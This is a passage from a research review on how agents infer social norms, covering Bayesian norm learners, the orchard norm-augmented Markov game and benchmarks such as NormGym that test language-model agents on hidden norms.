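| Share of runs ignoring the norm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
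| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the learner correctly assumes that the behaviour it learns from contains no violations. The agent would still break the norm in 8% of its runs, so violations in that behaviour can't be the cause. With only three trials per row, the higher precision at 0.10 is probably due to chance.

These precision figures are less impressive than they look, because the obligation seldom applies. If one of the five blocks is red, a robot that knows no norms breaks the obligation only if it doesn't move the red block last (probability 4/5), puts it in zone 1 (1/3) and puts the next block outside zone 2 (2/3). That happens in at most 18% of runs, so the robot's precision is at least 0.82. With two red blocks, its precision is at least 0.64. Cranefield and Dhiman don't report this baseline.

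Choosing the expression with the highest posterior probability, instead of the most visited one, gives better evidence. This method identified the true norm or an equivalent one when no more than about a quarter of the runs ignored the norm. When more runs ignored it, "no norm" sometimes had a higher posterior than the true norm, because the evidence was too weak to overcome the high prior for "no norm". More runs should eventually correct this, as long as the learner has the correct share of runs that ignore the norm.

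The two ways of choosing differ because the searches had not converged. Cranefield and Dhiman used a standard statistic that compares the variation between searches with the variation within them. It should fall towards 1 as the searches get longer, but it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. The visit counts were therefore unreliable estimates of the posterior, although the searches still found good candidates.

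Searching the grammar offers no clear advantage where a list of norms is practical. On the travel graph from the 2016 comparison, when 1% of travellers ignored the norms, the search had 68% precision and 90% recall, while the list method had 65% and 96%. When 30% ignored them, the search was worse on both measures.

### Obligations between governments

In the block experiment, Cranefield and Dhiman chose the true norm and gave the observer the rate at which the robot ignored it. Murali and colleagues knew neither the true norms nor how often they were ignored in their study of international politics. Their data came from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. They selected events between pairs of governments from June 2018 to June 2019. Each event belongs to one of 20 types, such as "consult", "threaten" or "disapprove".

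To get something like runs, Murali and colleagues grouped events that appeared in the same news report. If one report mentioned events A and B and another mentioned B and C, all three went in the same group. They then split each group by pair of countries and ordered the events by date. Some sequences initially had as many as 20,000 events, partly because many unrelated reports mentioned the same famous events as background. Murali and colleagues made a separate copy of such an event for each mention and removed reports with ambiguous identifiers. This left 513,906 sequences, the longest with 161 events.

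They considered 1,640 candidate norms. Some apply to every sequence, such as an obligation to consult the other country. Others take effect after an event, such as an obligation to consult a country that has consulted you.

Governments have no known plan library, so the researchers needed another way to calculate how probable a sequence of events would be without norms. They used a *sequence memoizer* trained on the entire dataset as the "no norm" hypothesis. A sequence memoizer is a statistical language model that predicts the next event from all the previous ones.

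When a norm applies, the model assumes that a country decides whether to comply, and that the other country may sanction a violation. Expressions of disapproval, rejections and reductions in relations count as sanctions. The researchers estimated a separate compliance rate for each norm,

$$p_{\text{comp}}=\frac{t-v+1}{t+2},$$

where t is the number of times the norm applied and v the number of violations. They estimated the sanction rate in the same way, from the share of violations followed by a sanction.

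The learner found 173 norms more probable than the absence of norms. These had the most support:

| Inferred obligation | Log odds | Compliance rate | Sanction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult the other country | 75,355 | 22.5% | 1.1% |
| Consult a country that has consulted you | 65,428 | 49.7% | 1.9% |
| Express an intention to cooperate | 21,551 | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Express this intention to a country that has expressed it to you | 14,569 | 28.8% | 2.5% |
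| Cooperate diplomatically with a country that has done so with you | 13,814 | 18.9% | 3.2% |
| Express an intention to cooperate after consulting | 12,092 | 2.0% | 0.9% |

Countries broke the last of these obligations 228,017 times out of 232,767. The estimated compliance rate falls to match the behaviour, so violations alone, however many, cannot rule out a norm.

The first two obligations are not independent discoveries. Both have 115,633 fulfilments, apparently because both count the sequences in which each country consulted the other. If the database records each meeting once per government, it will produce this pattern without any norm of reciprocity.

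Missing reports and the lack of deadlines also create problems. A consultation that no newspaper covers looks like a violation. A sequence with a single event, such as one government criticising another, also looks like a violation because neither government went on to consult.

### A "no norm" model trained on the governments' behaviour

Unlike a plan library, which describes what agents could do, the memoizer describes what governments actually did, including any effect of norms. The method therefore can't detect a norm that everybody obeys. If governments always obeyed a prohibition on assaulting each other, the memoizer would learn that assaults never happen, and adding the prohibition would not improve its predictions.

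This may partly explain why only 16 of the 173 norms are prohibitions, and why all 16 take effect only after some other event. Alcaraz lists Bayesian analysis of event sequences as one way to detect prohibitions without seeing enforcement, but here it found no general prohibition on assault or fighting.

Imperfect compliance raises a different difficulty. Let A be the set of sequences that contain the obligatory event. For any probability model,

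$$p(\sigma)=P(A)\,p(\sigma\mid A)+\bigl(1-P(A)\bigr)\,p(\sigma\mid \text{not }A).$$

An obligation with an estimated compliance rate works in roughly the same way. It divides the sequences into those that fulfil the obligation and those that don't, and weights the two groups by how often they occur. If the memoizer described the sequences perfectly, this division could not improve on it, whether or not the obligation was real. The large log odds therefore show that the division captures something the memoizer misses, which could be a norm or merely a difference between friendly and hostile exchanges.

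### Judging the result without knowing the true norms

Murali and colleagues tested whether the improvement could be due to chance. They used the memoizer to generate 58 artificial datasets of the same size, with no norms added, and compared how well the memoizer and the top norm's model fitted each one. The norm's model fitted better than the memoizer on the real data but worse on all 58 artificial datasets, which gives a p-value below 0.017.

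The test is good evidence that the memoizer is an incomplete description of the real data. But we should expect a rival model to lose on data the memoizer generated, because the memoizer is exactly the right model for that data. Any model that captured a pattern the memoizer misses could pass the same test, even a model without norms.

A stronger test would use one year's data to estimate the compliance rates and train the memoizer, then compare predictions for the next year. It should also include a rival model that divides sequences into friendly and hostile ones without assuming any obligation. Better predictions would still not show that a norm exists. Tan and Ong leave statistical regularities out of their model of norms because people can learn them directly from observation, and they treat the step from a regularity to a rule as a separate question.

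Murali and colleagues see some reason to regard their findings as real norms because sanctions followed some violations of every one. But governments criticise each other for many reasons, and any expression of disapproval after the obligation takes effect can count as a sanction for failing to consult. The 1.1% sanction rate for the top norm would support their view only if disapproval were rarer when both countries had consulted, and the paper doesn't give the rate for those cases.

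Researchers could also insert norms with known compliance rates into artificial data and check whether the method recovers them. As in the block experiment, this would directly measure how many false norms the method reports and how many real ones it misses. Murali and colleagues call their study a first step and want social scientists to validate the findings from the real data, since news records can't show whether governments believe they are obliged to consult.

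## Agents that assume everyone else follows shared norms

An observer who knows what an agent wants can often notice when it passes up something it wants or goes to trouble for no gain of its own. A norm may be the reason. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built their orchard learner on this idea. It assumes that the other agents all know the same norms and mostly comply with them while pursuing their own rewards. When every agent in a group learns under this assumption, the group can create new norms.

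### Duty and desire

In a 2019 study, Tan and Ong asked people to judge whether a norm existed. They describe a visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees a diner carry a tray to the far end of the room. The diner may like returning trays, or a norm may require it. Few people would walk that far for pleasure, so a long walk is better evidence of a norm than a short one.

Suppose diners return their trays with these probabilities:

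| | No norm | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| The diner doesn't want to return the tray | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| The diner wants to return it | 0.8 | 0.95 |

Seeing the diner return the tray raises the visitor's odds that a norm exists by a factor of 7 if the visitor knows the diner didn't want to return it. The factor is only 1.2 if the visitor knows the diner wanted to, and 2.5 if the visitor doesn't know but thinks that 30% of diners want to.

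Desires vary from person to person, but a norm applies to everyone in the same setting. Seeing five different diners return their trays therefore multiplies a visitor's odds that returning trays is a norm by 98. Seeing one diner do it on five different days multiplies them by only 3.6, because that diner may just like returning trays.

Tan and Ong compared three models of how people think norms work, along with two cut-down versions. One group of participants supplied the probabilities that the models needed, and the models then predicted another group's judgments about norms and desires. These are the correlations with those judgments, where 1 is a perfect match:

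| Model | Tray story | Litter story |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect desires, and both affect actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The first model has the highest average, but its lead over the next two is small, and in the tray story it did no better than the model without norms. The participants' direct ratings support the first model more strongly. They thought that a norm makes people want to return their trays, and that it also makes people more likely to return them regardless of what they want.

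The study gives only indirect support for the claim about actions that take effort. The stories didn't vary the length of the walk, and before anyone had acted, many participants were already sure that the norm existed, so seeing people comply could not raise their belief much.

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, tested similar reasoning about relationships rather than norms, in six experiments with 1,554 participants. An observer who sees two people bite from the same burrito may conclude that they are close, but they may also be very hungry or have no easy way to get a knife. The paper's model weighs the pair's desire for the food against the effort and social discomfort of each way of eating it, and it captured how participants traded off these explanations.

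### Rewards, norms and planned actions

In the orchard, agents eat apples. The apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby and more slowly when the river is dirty. Each agent has its own territory and one of three roles: cleaner, farmer or egalitarian.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan describe this setting as a *norm-augmented Markov game*. In an ordinary Markov game, several agents act at each step, their actions together determine the next state, and each agent collects its own rewards. The augmented version gives each agent a degree of belief in every possible norm and a cost for violating it. The reward of agent i becomes

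$$R'_i = R_i-\sum_{\nu}P_i(\nu)\,C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h),$$

where R<sub>i</sub> is the ordinary reward, P<sub>i</sub>(ν) is the agent's belief in norm ν, C<sub>i</sub>(ν) is the cost it attaches to a violation, and ν(h) is 1 if its history h violates the norm and 0 otherwise. An apple is worth 1 and a violation costs 1. An agent that gives a probability of 0.6 to a ban on taking its neighbours' apples therefore expects to lose 0.6 by taking one, and still comes out ahead.

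The agents in the experiments use simpler rules to handle their uncertainty. Some obey only the norms to which they assign a probability of at least 0.95. Others randomly draw a set of norms, including each norm with the probability they assign to it, and obey that set for 10 or 15 steps before drawing again.

To learn from another agent's action, the learner works out what an agent that knew the norm would have planned. Let Q<sup>ν</sup>(s, a) be the total reward such an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s, with later rewards discounted and violations charged. When an obligation takes effect, the agent plans to fulfil it, for which it earns a reward of 1. The learner then assumes that

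$$\pi(a\mid s,\nu)=\frac{e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a')}}.$$

A violation has a lower Q-value than it would have without the norm, so it becomes less probable, but its probability never reaches zero.

Suppose an agent can either break a prohibition or do something else worth nothing, and ignore any later rewards. The effect on the odds of the norm depends on how tempting the violation was:

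| Gain from the forbidden act | Its probability with no norm | Its probability with the norm | Complying multiplies the odds by | Violating multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 2.51 | 0.92 |
| 1 (an apple) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 1.86 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.03 | 0.38 |

Compliance is strong evidence for a norm when the agent passes up a large gain, but almost no evidence when the agent is only avoiding something unpleasant. A violation is strong evidence against the norm only if the agent had little reason to commit it.

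The violation cost plays much the same role as the compliance rate in the 2016 odds model. With a cost of 1, any violation in this example multiplies the odds by at least 0.37. With a cost of 10, the minimum is 0.00005, and an infinite cost restores the no-violation assumption. Unlike a fixed compliance rate, the cost allows for more violations when the temptation is greater.

The learner initially gives each norm a probability of 0.05 and accepts it at 0.95, which requires the odds to rise by a factor of 361. In the simplified example, ten passed-up apples are enough. Three agents produce 900 actions in 300 steps, so the learner can accept a norm quickly, whether or not the norm is real. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that methods that learn habits by trial and error, without a model of the world, need millions of steps.

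### Three experienced agents and one learner

In the passive learning experiment, a single learner watched three experienced agents, one in each role, for 300 steps. The experienced agents were certain of the norms, and the learner considered 68 candidate norms. Up to five norms were in force, two prohibitions and three obligations. For example, agents could not enter a square with apples in somebody else's territory, and cleaners had to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. There were 13 runs for each condition.

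The table shows the averages at the end of the runs. The last column is a rough estimate calculated from the other three.

| Norms in force | Precision | Recall | Norms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.57 | About 10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.82 | About 14 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.83 | About 14 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.83 | About 15 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.83 | About 13 |

The learner accepted roughly 9 to 12 false norms in every condition, so precision rises down the table mainly because there are more true norms to find. The learner still did better than one that accepted all 68 candidates, which would have a precision of 0.07 with five norms in force and 0.01 with one.

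### Failed attempts at compliance

The learner's average belief that farmers were obliged to pay their cleaner reached only 0.4, short of the 0.95 it needed, probably because farmers had to chase the cleaner before they could pay.

A chase could in principle count as evidence of the obligation, because the learner compares each step with what a farmer under the obligation would do. But the planner discounts later rewards by 10% per step. If the farmer needs ten more steps to pay, stepping towards the cleaner is worth 0.39, and stepping away, which raises the number to twelve, is worth 0.31. If these were the farmer's only options, the model would predict a step towards the cleaner just 52% of the time. A determined chase would therefore look much like wandering, which may partly explain why the learner treated it as such weak evidence.

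One possible repair is to infer what an agent was trying to do. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model agents that plan only a limited distance ahead, carry out the partial plan and then plan again. In one example, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door, without realising that it should have collected two other keys first, and gets stuck. Their program still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a short-sighted planner with that goal would plausibly make this mistake.

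The program's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight people over ten runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. The correlation was 0.51 for a method that, like the orchard learner, assumes agents know the value of every option but choose each action with some random noise. The sample is small, though the gap between the two correlations is large.

A later paper, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), extends this model to agents that confuse their goal with a similar one and agents that carry out an action they hadn't planned. A carer who picks up yesterday's diet sheet by mistake makes the first kind of error. A norm learner with the extended model could treat the carer as someone trying to comply.

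Neither paper applies the method to norms. Inferring that a farmer wants to pay the cleaner does not show whether a norm requires it. To infer a norm, the learner would also need to see several farmers chase their cleaners, or know that farmers would rather keep their apples.

### Accidental compliance

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use the term "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions" for cases like the false ban on moving while more than 55% of the river was dirty. The other agents' cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty, so no agent could break the ban.

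The ban resembles the false norms that Oren and Meneguzzi's algorithm infers about unreachable states, but the mechanism is probably different. An agent in a fairly clean orchard can walk about whether or not the ban exists, so its steps are weak evidence about the ban. But the learner's planner looks up to 20 steps ahead, and an agent that would have to stand still beside a filthy river has good reason to clean it in time. The learner therefore treats cleaning as evidence for the ban, although the agents cleaned because of a different norm.

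Accidental regularities can also come from the surroundings. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, give the example of animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same water source. They call this *environmental scaffolding* because the landscape produces the pattern and the animals do nothing to enforce it.

A learner could try to recognise such cases by asking whether the agents would have entered the avoided state if no norm had forbidden it. In the orchard they would not have, because the cleaning obligation alone kept the river below 55%. The learner has to consider the two norms together to work this out.

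### Norms that follow from other norms

The orchard learner cannot do this because it scores each norm as if it were the only one that applied. With 68 candidates there are 2<sup>68</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>, possible sets of norms, so calculating the probability of each set is impractical. As in the 2016 model, a norm that already explains the behaviour does not lower the scores of competing norms.

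Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan identify this as the second cause of the learner's false norms, after accidental compliance. It matters because many of their candidate norms overlap. Seven of them require cleaners to clean the river once it is dirty enough, with thresholds from 30% to 60% in steps of 5%. Only the 30% norm was in force, but a cleaner who obeys it also obeys the other six. Cleaning at 60% is compatible with all seven.

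Some of the low precision therefore comes from how the experimenters counted norms. A learner that accepts all seven has a precision of one seventh on this group, although the six extra norms require nothing that the true one doesn't. They would not lower the score if it were measured over plans, as Cranefield and colleagues propose. The ban on moving beside a dirty river is a more serious mistake because it would change what an agent does. The paper does not give the number of false norms of each kind, so it is unclear how much worse the learner would behave.

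Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, object that this approach can teach agents "silly" norms, which they consider unacceptable in medicine. Their agents also practise the norms in a simulated clinic to test whether they are valid. The agents learned two genuine clinical protocols from a list that also contained 30 control norms, and formed no strong belief in any invalid norm. But practice helps only if the environment reveals which norms are valid. Agents in a clinic can compare a treatment with its results, while a newcomer who avoids moving beside a dirty river gets no sign that moving there would have been fine.

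### When every agent is a learner

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then removed the experienced agents. Three learners, one in each role, started with no norms in force and a belief of 0.05 in each candidate norm. Every 15 steps, they drew a new set of norms to obey.

With 68 candidate norms, each learner starts by obeying between three and four, chosen at random. The other learners assume that everyone else already knows the norms with certainty, so they mistake these random choices for informed compliance. They come to believe more strongly in the norms they see obeyed and are more likely to obey them in the next round, which gives the first learner evidence for norms it had picked by chance.

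The three learners came to agree on a set of norms. Their average belief in the leading norms rose gradually, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the product of their three beliefs) rose sharply later. The geometric mean approaches 1 only when all three learners believe a norm, so its rise shows when they reached agreement. If two learners believe a norm with probability 0.99 and the third with 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.66 but the geometric mean is only 0.21.

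These are some of the norms that emerged most often. The paper gives their frequencies as percentages, such as "0.61%", but these must be fractions, since one run out of 13 is about 8%.

| Norm | Runs in which it emerged |
|---|---|
| Don't move when the river is more than 55% dirty | 8 of 13 |
| Don't move when the river is more than 60% dirty | 8 of 13 |
| Egalitarians must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty | 8 of 13 |
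| Don't move while facing east | 6 of 13 |
| Don't enter squares that are not your property | 4 of 13 |
| Don't move while facing west | 4 of 13 |

The cleaning obligation is useful. In a separate comparison, agents collected more apples and fewer fields dried out when the five original norms were in force, and the cleaning obligations seemed to help most. The bans on moving while facing east or west serve no purpose. The bans on moving beside a dirty river could do harm, since they would forbid an agent from walking to the river to clean it.

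Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that the violation cost sustains such norms. The agents lose reward whenever they break a norm they believe in, even one that benefits nobody. The researchers expect that agents that chose their norms more strategically would settle on better ones.

The same feedback can destroy useful norms. In another experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and a newcomer with weak beliefs replaced each one that died. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations disappeared, and even lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them. Each obligation applied to a single role held by two agents, so a newcomer had only one other agent to learn from.

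Choosing norms at random probably made this worse. Agents in this experiment drew a new set of norms every 10 steps and abandoned any obligation not in it. An agent that needs 30 steps to fulfil an obligation has to draw it three times in a row. The chance of that is 73% with a belief of 0.9, but only 12.5% with a belief of 0.5. Compliance therefore falls much faster than belief, and the next newcomer sees even less of it.

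### Whether an inferred norm that everyone follows is still false

The first learner to infer the ban on moving while facing east is mistaken, because no such norm is in force. Once all three learners accept the ban, they comply with it, expect each other to comply, and each is worse off for breaking it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this a *normative equilibrium*, in which the agents share beliefs about the norms, expect to comply with them nearly all the time and have no incentive to deviate. By this definition the belief has become true, even though the evidence for it was misleading.

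Anagnou and Salge use a stricter definition. They count a regularity as a norm only if the community maintains it by rewarding or punishing its members in some way, and if similar communities could have settled on a different one. They cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages. Nearly everyone in a village used the same terms for sharing crops between landowner and labourer, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

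The ban on facing east meets the second condition, since it emerged in some runs and not in others. It is doubtful whether it meets the first, because nobody in the orchard reacts to an agent that breaks the ban, and the penalty for a violation comes from the agent's own design. But the agents do influence each other, because each one's compliance strengthens the others' belief. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* requires a pattern of sanctioning, so by its definition the ban is only a convention.

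A learner that rejected every norm without a purpose would miss some real ones. *Reading the Room* (2026) points out that human societies are full of arbitrary norms that people consistently enforce, such as dress codes and greeting rituals. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that "silly rules", which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, can make a system of norms more robust and adaptable.

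Whether a norm inferred by a newcomer is correct depends on which other agents are present. A fourth agent that joins the three converged learners and infers the ban will predict their behaviour correctly. In the passive experiment, the learner's belief that agents must not move beside a dirty river remained an error because the experienced agents did not share it. A single robot that joins a care home is in the same position as that learner. If the home later replaces all its staff with robots of the same kind, they could turn the first robot's mistakes into the home's norms.

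Such norms can also be fragile. In the simplified model, a violation that brings no gain multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.54, so five violations would reduce a belief of 0.95 to 0.46. But agents that dislike breaking norms seldom commit such violations. People can get stuck in a similar way through what psychologists call *pluralistic ignorance*, in which nearly every member of a group privately rejects a practice but believes that the others accept it, and goes along with it to be a good member. The orchard agents, however, sincerely believe in the norm, so asking them about it would not expose the mistake.

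## Language model agents that must infer a hidden norm

The orchard learner starts with 68 candidate norms and a formula for updating its belief in each one. An agent built on a large language model must instead think of possible norms itself and work out in words how each observation bears on them. Li and colleagues built NormGym to test how well such agents do this.

### How NormGym works

A newcomer enters a small grid world, such as a café, with five to nine other agents. Each agent has two errands to complete in order, for example ordering at the counter and then leaving by a particular door. One hidden norm applies to everybody. Li and colleagues wrote 50 such norms, of four kinds:

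- 12 access norms restrict where agents may go. In one of them, nobody may leave through the left door.
- 11 procedure norms restrict how or when agents may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- 16 coordination norms give the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a zigzag.
- 11 allocation norms share out seats, doors and space. In one, agents in orange shirts must sit at the top left, green at the bottom left and blue at the bottom right.

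The norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model can't recall them from its training data.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it sees the grid, chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm. It loses 20 points for each violation, twice the reward for completing an errand. At least one other agent plans its routes without regard to the norm, so the newcomer can also see other agents break it and get a red cross.

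After 200 steps, the newcomer can no longer change its guess. It then faces three test episodes in the same café and three in a different setting, such as a bank. Li and colleagues designed the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A planner that ignores the norm thus provides a baseline score of zero.

### What an unpunished move shows

Every violation gets a cross, so a newcomer can safely treat voluntary moves without a cross as permitted. The no-violation assumption holds for these moves, though not for the full record. If Oren and Meneguzzi's basic algorithm learned permissions only from these moves, it could delete a candidate norm after a single counterexample without losing the true norm.

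The punished moves rule out further candidates. Suppose the newcomer knows that the norm is one of six from the library: everybody must leave by the left, bottom or right door, or nobody may leave by one of those doors. Three departures can be enough to identify it:

| Departure | Cross? | Norms ruled out | Norms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | No | Only bottom, only right, never left | Only left, never bottom, never right |
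| Bottom door | Yes | Never right | Only left, never bottom |
| Right door | No | Only left | Never bottom |

The second departure rules out "never right" because that norm would have allowed the bottom door, leaving the cross unexplained.

The safe reading has one exception. Agents that collide can push each other into a neighbouring cell, and a push never counts as a violation. An agent pushed into a forbidden zone therefore receives no cross. A learner that took this as permission would wrongly reject a true norm. A red exclamation mark shows which agents have collided, so a careful learner can ignore these moves.

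### How well the models did

An agent passes a test if it completes both errands without a single violation. Li and colleagues call this joint success.

| Agent | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new setting | Errands completed, same café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Four small open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% | 3.0–49.7% |
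| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol usually obeys a norm that it knows, so its main difficulty is finding the norm. Which norms are difficult also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5 did better on queues in the café, passing 66.7% of the tests against GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation norms, with 48.5% against 30.3%.

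The small models were Ministral-3-8B, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. The companies behind the three large models have since released stronger ones that Li and colleagues did not test, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed these three newer models at or near the top of an index of general AI capability.

For the human score of 88.0%, Li and colleagues counted only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each attempted two norms out of a random selection of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm. The score corresponds to success on 22 of the 25 norms. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of only 41% would be enough to produce this result. The score shows that people can learn most of these norms, as Li and colleagues wanted to check, but not that a typical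 person does better than Claude Opus 5.

Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error, for a million steps on each norm. In the café, these learners passed only 8% to 13% of the tests. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they completed nearly all their errands. With penalties, they completed at most 16%, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they only waited.

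### A false prohibition that outlasted 173 counterexamples

From step 40, GPT-5.6 Sol falsely believed that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another group. It held this belief until step 96, when it received a penalty for one of its own moves. In that time, 173 unpunished moves contradicted the belief, about three per step.

A learner that drops a norm after one counterexample would have abandoned this belief at the first of the 173 moves. The prompt states that a cross marks a violation but not that every violation gets one, so a cautious model might have needed more evidence. It would not have needed much more, because in Cranefield and colleagues' odds model, which allows for unpunished violations, each such move would have divided the odds of the ban by about 50.

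The penalty that finally changed the model's belief was weaker evidence than any of those moves, because it contradicted the belief only if the belief would have allowed the penalized move. The deletion learner gives up true norms too easily when violations go unmarked, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol held on to a false norm for too long in a world where every violation was marked.

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge to rate how closely each model's stated belief matched the true norm. Across the runs, beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw other agents' violations, and hardly at all after it saw compliant behaviour. The stronger models made most of their improvement in the first 50 steps, although they kept breaking norms and receiving penalties afterwards. By contrast, the human participants mostly reported learning from other agents, or equally from other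 agents and their own violations.

Part of this difference is expected, because most compliant moves repeat something the newcomer has already seen, and even an ideal learner would seldom change its belief after one. The models' memory also favours their own mistakes, since it contains the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps at which the model was penalised. It has no separate record of other agents' crosses, which appear only in the current image unless the model mentions them in its reasoning. But memory can't explain the case of the 173 moves, because new counterexamples kept appearing at a rate of three per step. More probably, the model never compared the agents' positions with its own rule.

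An agent that obeys a false prohibition also gets no evidence against it from its own moves. Similarly, people and models often test mostly cases that fit their current guess. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a set of games in which a model has to discover a hidden rule, models that did this were much less likely to find the rule.

The models' final beliefs contain many false norms. Claude Opus 5 often stated four or more rules, although only one norm was in force. The judge classified 43% of its rules as additions with no basis in the true norm and 29% as repetitions of the task instructions. Without the repetitions, the share of unfounded additions rises to about three in five. In one run it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added that agents had to take a particular exit route and avoid areas around the queue and the doors. Rules like these may only lengthen an agent's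 route, which could be why Claude Opus 5 still had the highest joint success. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the additions conflicted with moves that had already gone unpunished.

### Training on other norms

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most successful version was trained both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm. It passed 7 of the 51 café tests (13.7%), while the original model passed none.

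The training taught the model the skills it practised. On separate examples with unfamiliar norms, where half of the examples were violations, the original model judged 53.4% correctly, barely better than guessing, and the trained model judged 83.6% correctly. But when the trained model had to learn a norm by taking part, its stated beliefs still hardly changed after it saw what other agents did. It could judge a move against the evidence when asked, but did not do so unprompted to improve its own guess about the norm. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

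### Habits that nobody enforces

An agent could also score well by copying everything the others do, without working out which behaviour the norm requires. To check for this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had passed every test and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. These agents all left by the same door for some norms, and moved one step and then waited one step for the rest.

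The newcomer can't rule out that such a habit is an obligation just by watching, because nobody departs from it. It has to notice that the crosses are unrelated to the habit, or depart from the habit and see whether a cross appears. GPT-5.6 Sol still passed every test on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which prohibited using a door. For one of them, it missed the prohibition and explained the other agents' pauses with a false rule about queueing and right of way. The result suggests that the model's successes were not mere imitation, but this evidence covers only norms that the model had already mastered.

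*Reading the Room* found much more copying in a test with weaker models. A newcomer joins two experienced agents to debate exam questions. The experienced agents always follow one of 48 hidden norms about the form of their messages, such as using an arrow symbol, staying under 30 words or writing "drendal" instead of "and". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the others refuse to share their reasoning and reply only "No response." The newcomer only watches at first, but by the end of the 50 questions it always takes part.

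The newcomer, a small model (Gemma-3 4B), rarely followed the norm when it had only a memory of earlier debates. Using Claude Sonnet instead made little difference. The experimenters then added a second model that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the community. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, the messages satisfied the norm 68.5% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano. The best of the four editing methods, averaging 61.4%, made each message resemble the transcripts without stating a norm. Norms that called for a small insertion, such as a symbol, were the easiest, satisfied 60.8% of the time, while those that required a word an exact number of times were among the hardest, at 17.2%.

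Next, the experimenters gave individual experienced agents habits that nobody enforced. Editors that followed the norm more often also copied the habits more often, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one run, the norm required a lightning symbol, but the editor described it as also requiring a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another run, the norm required a star, but the editor described it as requiring only "velmish".

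The no-violation assumption would have helped here, because the experienced agents never broke the norm in their messages. A learner that deletes a candidate norm after one counterexample would have discarded each personal habit as soon as it read an experienced agent's message that lacked the habit.

The instructions explain some of the copying. In the method that never states a norm, they tell the editor to make messages consistent with the "communication patterns" in the transcripts, which include personal habits. In the other methods, the instructions explicitly request the norm, but the editors copied habits too. Editors copied somewhat less in the two methods that place the most emphasis on refusals.

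The experimenters also limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the experienced agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying them would use up much of the limit. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, both the newcomer's accuracy and its compliance with the norm fell by more than half. The paper concludes that the models kept copying, whereas children copy pointless actions less when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the falls in accuracy and compliance, not from a count of the copied habits.

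### Norms in group chats

Some tests use more familiar norms. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) showed eight models 38 invented group chats whose members follow an unstated norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with a single word. Each model then wrote the next message. The chats contained examples of compliance but no sanctions.

On average, the models followed the norm in 33.2% of the chats. A hint that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant raised this to 46.1%. Claude Fable 5 improved from 47.4% to 81.6%, while GPT-5.5 hardly changed. The scores without the hint are low partly because Winiarek and colleagues left out chats in which a model complied without having seen any examples.

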